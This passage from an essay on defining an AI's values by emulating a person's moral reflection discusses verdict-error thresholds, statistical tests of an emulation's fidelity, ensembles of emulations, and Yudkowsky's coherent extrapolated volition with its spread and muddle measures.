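| An emulation of her neighbour reaches her verdict | Counts | Fails, because the reasons moved someone else | Unclear | Same as for her own verdict |

The argument for accepting the noise-free emulation is that random synaptic failures are not reasons, so a person loses nothing she values when they are removed, just as she loses nothing she values when her hand stops shaking. But, as with the emulation that always concludes A, the verdicts that disappear may have reflected real doubt.

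Removing the noise does not remove chaos. In the simulations by Izhikevich and Edelman and by Nolte and colleagues, the effects of one extra spike still spread through the network with the noise switched off. Engineers could therefore start the noise-free emulation from many slightly different states and see whether its verdicts varied. If every verdict were A, that would be evidence either that A is robust or that the missing noise would have helped produce other verdicts. Running the emulation again with the noise restored would help to distinguish these explanations.

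### Parfit's spectrum

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells, changing her body and mind together. The range runs from replacing nothing to destroying her and creating a copy of Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that replacing any particular handful of cells along the way could determine whether she survives. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases there may be no answer to whether the resulting person is still her, and that what matters is how much psychological connection remains. Strohminger and Nichols mention evidence that ordinary people also think someone can partly survive a change.

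We can imagine a similar range of emulations. Suppose the source person has 1,000 dispositions that affect her moral reasoning. The first emulation is an exact copy of her, each later one has one more of these dispositions replaced with a stranger's, and the last is the stranger. No single replacement seems to turn her reflection into somebody else's.

Her verdicts may change more abruptly. The emulation's most common answer to a given question may change at a definite step, but that step will differ between questions. Her view that torture is wrong might last through all 1,000 replacements, because the stranger shares it. Her view about creating extra happy people might change after a dozen. Agreeing with her also doesn't make the emulation's reflection her own, since the stranger at the far end agrees with her about torture but is a different person.

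A definition of an AI's values can still set a sharp threshold, even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. People mature gradually, but the law needs an age of adulthood, and eighteen is a reasonable one. The designers could say that a verdict counts only if the estimated error in verdicts is below 0.10. They could choose a stricter threshold, such as 0.05, if they thought adopting a false verdict was worse than discarding a true one. They would also have to say what happens when a verdict fails, since otherwise the AI would have no goal. The AI might fall back on the source person's present judgments, or on other people's verdicts, and avoid irreversible actions.

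The weakness of a sharp line is that a tiny difference near it has a large effect. With a line at 0.10, an estimate of 0.099 gives the verdict full authority and an estimate of 0.101 gives it none. The designers could instead reduce the weight gradually, for instance with the rule

weight = 1 − (error in verdicts)/0.30,

with no weight for errors above 0.30. The fallback would receive whatever weight was left. An error of 0.08 would then give the verdict a weight of 0.73, and moving from 0.099 to 0.101 would change the weight by less than 0.01. The figure of 0.30 is as arbitrary as 0.10 was, but a small mistake in choosing it does much less damage.

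Grading suits questions on which an AI can compromise, such as how to divide resources between present and future people. But if the verdict favours an irreversible change to human nature and the fallback forbids it, weighting them 0.73 and 0.27 does not produce a sensible mixture. For choices like that, the designers would need a cutoff for acceptable error, and they would have good reason to set it lower than the error they would accept elsewhere.

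## How an emulation's moral fidelity could be tested

A cutoff for acceptable error is useful only if someone can estimate the error. The most direct check would compare the emulation's verdict with the one the original person would reach after the same centuries of thought, but nobody will ever have the person's verdict. The available tests rely on indirect comparisons, such as between answers to short questions or between the conclusions of two different models.

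### Whether a fragile mind is harder to copy

A 2015 exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned how much such comparisons can achieve. It began with the post *Human Minds are Fragile*, which questions whether specifying and simulating a human-like mind is easier than teaching an AI values directly, through code or language. Christiano's proposal and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition both seem to assume that it is. The usual reason is that values are fragile, so a small mistake in stating them could be disastrous. The post argues that minds are fragile too, citing the effects of magnetic interference with the amygdala (a region involved in fear and aggression), a small dose of LSD, and the removal of part of the vmPFC. If such changes can transform someone's moral intuitions, describing her brain well enough to predict her may be as hard as specifying values, or harder.

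Several readers doubted the examples. One agreed that magnetic stimulation can make particular fingers twitch or briefly stop someone from speaking, but said the effects of brain damage on individuals remain hard to predict. Another said that people who become violent after an injury often find their own actions morally reprehensible, so their moral beliefs may have survived. The lesion and stimulation experiments also suggest that minds are less fragile than the post claims. Still, the post's argument requires only that some small errors have large moral effects, and the citalopram experiment makes that plausible.

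Christiano replied that sensitivity should make a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model behaves very differently from her, it makes bad predictions, and observers can quickly reject it. He accepted that a computer malfunctions if someone randomly flips bits in its memory, but this hardly matters for predicting a computer whose bits stay as they are. Likewise, a person's sensitivity to LSD doesn't make her hard to predict when she is sober.

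His reply works well for large errors. Suppose the source person approves of 20% of the harms in a set of dilemmas, and a faulty model of her predicts 54%, a difference like one vmPFC damage might cause. An observer who initially considered the faulty model and an accurate one equally likely would typically favour the accurate one by 20 to 1 after about 12 of her answers. If she approved of 50% and the faulty model predicted 55%, reaching the same confidence would take about 600 answers. If the two models predicted the same answers in every situation that anyone had observed, no number of answers in those situations would distinguish them.

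The post's author focused on this last possibility in a response a week later. Brains are robust against the problems that animals meet, such as ageing or hunting in new surroundings, but they did not evolve to withstand changes that are possible only in software. Suppose engineers accept a model once its behaviour differs from the person's by less than some small amount. The model might work much as the person's brain does, and so be just as sensitive to faults in, say, its virtual adrenal glands. Or it might produce the same behaviour in a completely different way, in which case nobody could predict what it would do once its environment or inner structure changed.

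The second possibility is more serious, because the idealized computer and the centuries of learning in Christiano's proposal would change both. A brain-like model is less worrying, since a faithful copy should have the source person's sensitivities. The response limits Christiano's argument mainly to models that go wrong in the kinds of situation where people have observed the source person, but doesn't refute it.

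Christiano also argued that a description of a mind should support an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", rather than supply an AI's values directly. The instruction would lead the AI to ask people when the time comes, so the AI could follow it with a rather poor model of anyone's mind, as long as it actually asked. But he allowed that the AI might ask people in a hypothetical simulation, and then their answers would be only as reliable as the simulation of them.

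### Three thousand tests without a mismatch

Suppose the source person and her emulation answer the same n questions and agree on all of them. If the emulation's true rate of mismatches is r and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)^n.

This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean record therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

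If an emulation's judgments match the original person's in all 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its mismatch rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a reflection with 10,000 consequential judgments could still contain about 10 mismatches, and a single one could change the verdict if enough later conclusions depended on it.

Ten is an upper limit, and the most likely number is smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further predictions or decisions may backfire, and recommends combining the test results with whatever else is known. Someone who initially considered every mismatch rate equally likely should expect 3.3 mismatches in the 10,000 judgments, with a 77% chance of at least one. Another standard starting assumption, which favours rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the expected number to 1.7. The tests alone cannot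 show which assumption is better.

Human inconsistency causes a further problem, because even a perfect copy would usually disagree with the original person on some questions. If she gives her usual answer 99% of the time, an exact copy would disagree with her on about 59 of 3,000 questions. Testers could keep only the questions she always answers the same way, but that would leave out the close calls. Testing her on questions that require serious thought would also take a long time. At an hour each, 3,000 of them would take her 75 working weeks.

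The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 questions are 50 variations on each of 60 dilemmas, and the emulation always gets either all or none of a dilemma's variations right. The testers then have only 60 independent tests, so the limit rises to 5%, or 500 of the 10,000 judgments.

Software engineers have studied how much confidence a series of tests without failures justifies when the tests may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that an assessor then needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for the absence of failures. The assessor is in a better position if the program might have no faults at all, because a long record without failures makes that more likely. An emulation will certainly have faults, but it might have none that affect its moral judgments. *The Unnecessity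 of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions under which a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent ends up almost as confident as one who assumes they are.

More basically, the limit applies only to judgments like those in the tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) measures a program's reliability relative to its "operational profile", which describes how often people will use it in each way. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that the exact profile is difficult or impossible to know before release, and that the best testing plan for one profile may be poor for another. Nobody can list the questions an emulated person will face in her third century of life. If only 1% of her 10,000 judgments were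 of a kind missing from the tests, and half of those were mismatches, there would be 50 mismatches, five times the supposed limit.

Aircraft manufacturers manage a similar gap between testing and use. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new type of aircraft might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the fleet may eventually make 100 million to a billion. Since regulators can't require evidence about all those flights, they can require enough for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and then use that experience to support confidence in the next six.

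An AI could begin the same way, by following the emulated person's verdicts only on small and reversible matters. Christiano's original definition doesn't allow this, because it fixes the goal at the start. Experience would also be less informative than it is for aircraft, because a crash is obvious, whereas people might live for years with a mistaken moral verdict and never notice the mistake.

### Adding moral tasks to a test battery

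The test battery that Linssen and Koene propose doesn't cover moral judgment, but researchers could add tasks that psychologists already use. The source person and the emulation could judge stories in which intentions and results conflict, put a monetary value on a stranger's pain, and rate the same dilemmas in different orders. To test something closer to reflection, researchers could present an argument new to both, then record whether it changed their minds and which other beliefs they revised as a result. The source person and the emulation could also spend a month on the same reading list and write up their conclusions.

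These tasks should detect an error as severe as a brain injury and, with enough questions, perhaps one as large as the effect of citalopram. They would miss slow drift. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a trial finds no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A week of moral questions is like a trial with many patients and a very short follow-up.

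Linssen and Koene want every test to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it claims to measure and predicts real-world outcomes. Researchers could check a moral test's reliability by comparing scores on its two halves, but they have no completed three-hundred-year reflection against which to check its predictions.

If scanning destroys the brain, the source person has to take the tests before the scan. Her emulation might then remember her answers and repeat them, which would make it seem more accurate than it is. Testers could change the details of each question, though the emulation might still recognise the dilemma. If engineers had used some of her answers to adjust the emulation, they would have to test it against answers they hadn't used.

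### Comparing coarse and fine models

Two models of the same brain can reflect for as long as the computers last, so a comparison between them can run for longer than a month. Linssen and Koene mention a study that used tests of visual acuity to compare a detailed model of the primary visual cortex with a simplified one. They also suggest comparing versions of an emulation that differ in their time steps or numerical precision. Engineers could test moral reflection in the same way by giving a coarse and a fine emulation the same arguments, running each many times, and comparing how often they reached each verdict.

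If the coarse and detailed models differed, the coarse model would be leaving out something that matters to that question, or one of them would contain a mistake. If they agreed, the extra detail would probably be unnecessary, though they could also agree because they share an error.

Comparing a series of models would be more informative than comparing two. When modellers simplify a neuron by dividing it into fewer compartments, the error grows gradually, and according to Linssen and Koene there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough. Suppose engineers keep halving the time step, and the share of runs that conclude A goes from 52% to 63%, 68% and 69%. The share seems to be approaching a limit near 70%, so even smaller steps would make little difference. However, the model's equations determine this limit, and the source person's brain might not follow them.

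More detailed emulations also require far more computation. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the computation needed to simulate a century at level 4 is enough for only about five minutes at level 6. Engineers might therefore compare the two levels on brief moral judgments and use only the level 4 model for the long reflection. This comparison would detect differences in first reactions but miss any that develop slowly.

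### Removing components one at a time

Engineers could also switch off one component of an emulation, such as a neuromodulator or a type of glial cell, and see whether the emulation's moral judgments change. If the judgments changed a lot, they could put more effort into measuring that component accurately.

Disabling a component can also test whether it works as it should. If engineers disabled the vmPFC in an emulation, its answers should change as they do in patients with vmPFC damage. Drugs would allow a test against the source person's own responses. She could take citalopram before the scan, and engineers could later check whether simulated citalopram raised the amount of money the emulation would give up to spare a stranger pain by as much as the real drug had raised hers. An emulation that passed would have reproduced part of the mechanism behind her judgments as well as the judgments.

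Removing components one at a time misses those that can replace each other. If either of two circuits is enough to make someone notice other people's intentions, removing one will have no visible effect, even though losing both would be serious. Testing every pair in a model with 100 components would take 4,950 removals, compared with 100 for testing each component alone. Removal experiments also can't show that a component matters if the model omits it, as a model without neuropeptides would. And they are a poor guide to how accurate each part must be, because a component whose complete removal has a dramatic effect may tolerate small errors well.

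### Running many slightly different emulations

Engineers could test an emulation with an ensemble, as weather forecasters do with their models. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If most runs produce rain on Thursday, they forecast rain with some confidence, and if the runs disagree, they give a probability. Engineers might build 100 versions of an emulation, each with different values for whatever the scan left uncertain, and have every version reflect on the same moral question. The range of their verdicts is the ensemble's spread.

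Some of this spread would come from ordinary noise, so engineers would also have to rerun each version. Suppose the average version concludes A in 70 of 100 reruns. If all the versions had the same underlying tendency, chance alone would give their counts a standard deviation of about 5. A standard deviation of 15 would show that the uncertain details affect the verdict, and engineers could look for the ones responsible. If it were only about 5, the errors included in the ensemble would matter little to this question.

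An ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share, such as a mistaken learning rule. Engineers can vary the rule as well, but only in ways they think of.

Weather forecasters can test whether their ensembles are too confident by taking all the days on which they gave a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. Nobody can do this for the verdicts of long reflections. Engineers could check the predictions of an ensemble of emulations against a month of the source person's thinking, but success over a month would not show that the ensemble was reliable over a century.

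### Calibration on animals

Tests on animals would allow comparisons over a larger share of the lifespan. A mouse lives for about two years, so researchers could emulate a young one, run the emulation for two simulated years, and compare its learning and ageing with those of real mice. This might expose a faulty learning rule that a week of tests would miss. Researchers could also gradually degrade an accurate emulation to find out how much scanning error produces a given error in behaviour.

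If the scan destroys the brain, researchers could compare the emulated mouse only with similar mice, not with the later life of the same animal. They could therefore detect errors common to the species more easily than errors specific to the individual. Two years is also short compared with the proposed reflection. And animals don't construct moral theories, so even a perfect result would support the general method of emulation without showing that it preserves whatever makes a person accept one argument and reject another.

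### What an AI could do when emulations disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 emulations conclude A and 40 conclude B. The AI could abstain, leaving the matter to living people or to some fallback. This is sensible when waiting does little harm. But if the question is whether to stop a dangerous project, abstaining may amount to letting it go ahead.

Another option is to average the emulations' verdicts. This works for dividing resources, as does giving a verdict partial weight, but on other questions the average may be worse than either view. For example, half the emulations might want to let everyone redesign their own minds and the other half might want to let nobody do so, but all of them would dislike a world where only half the population could.

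Averaging numerical scores could also let one faulty emulation outweigh all the others. If 99 emulations give a plan a score of −1 and a faulty one gives it 1,000, the average is about 9, and the AI would favour a plan that almost all of them reject. Limiting every emulation to the same range of scores would prevent this, but an emulation that correctly saw enormous stakes could no longer give a score large enough to reflect them.

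The AI could instead act only on conclusions that the emulations share. They might disagree about population ethics but all oppose torture. Requiring unanimity would be too strict. If each of 100 emulations had an independent 1% chance of a mistake, all of them would agree on the right answer only 37% of the time, whereas at least 95 would agree on it more than 99.9% of the time. But a rule that required 95 to agree would give the AI no guidance on any question where the source person's own reruns would split 70 to 30.

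### Spread and muddle in Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early plan for handling such disagreement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, though it concerned the wishes of all humanity, not one emulated person. He imagined people who knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He proposed three quantities to describe how well this idealization works, and called them "ad hoc" because he expected to replace them with something more principled.

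Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's idealized wishes are unpredictable, random or too hard to compute, such as a 30% chance that she would want a banana tomorrow. The variation across an ensemble is one way to estimate spread, but his term also covers the ignorance of the AI predicting her wishes. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana once she had it but would complain indignantly if she didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealized wish to the person as she is now.

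Spread and muddle need different tests. Engineers can detect spread by comparing many runs, but muddle can appear within a single run. If an emulated person rejects a policy whenever it is in force and demands it whenever it is not, every run might show the same contradiction. The runs would then have no spread, but the AI would still have no clear instruction.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open where spread was significant, and to act only where people's idealized wishes agreed strongly and were neither spread nor muddled. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also wanted spread, muddle and distance to weaken recommendations to act much more than warnings against acting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might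 be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

An ensemble of emulations could follow the same pattern. The AI might need 90 of the 100 emulations to approve a drastic action, while 10 objections would be enough to block it. This would guard against many errors that make an emulation too enthusiastic, but a fault in a few emulations could also block something good. The rule also depends on how one describes a choice. Compulsory vaccination imposes something on people and also prevents deaths, so the AI would need a way to decide which standard applied.

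If spread and muddle together became too great, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He wanted failures to be visible and safe, and expected an AI that couldn't predict human moral judgments to fail early and harmlessly. This approach seems right for an AI that recognizes its own uncertainty, but it doesn't help with a faulty emulation that reaches the same wrong verdict every time, because its verdicts would show no spread.

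He revised part of the plan within two days because he came to think that rules requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design with a better one. He now treated the rules about agreement and influence as optional features of a pleasant future, which might or might not belong in the AI's initial design.

Yudkowsky did not expect to model anyone perfectly. He thought quantum events alone would make people diverge from any prediction, and that much of the fine detail might only add to the spread of possible outcomes. Large groups could still be predictable. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on something, even if it could not say who would agree. An emulation has only one source person, so individual errors cannot cancel out across a group. Even for humanity,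 he accepted that enough spread would defeat the proposal, because it would no longer make sense to speak of what people wanted.

He also thought that requiring the simulated people not to be conscious, to avoid creating and then ending real lives, might limit the accuracy of predictions about individuals or bias them systematically. An ensemble built under the same restriction would share the bias.

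As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether it was needed and thought it would be hard to set up safely. Even a very good future would contain things that horrified people today, just as life in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. A living source person who judged her own emulation's verdict would have the same difficulty, since her horror might come from an error in the emulation or from a moral truth she had not yet learned to accept.
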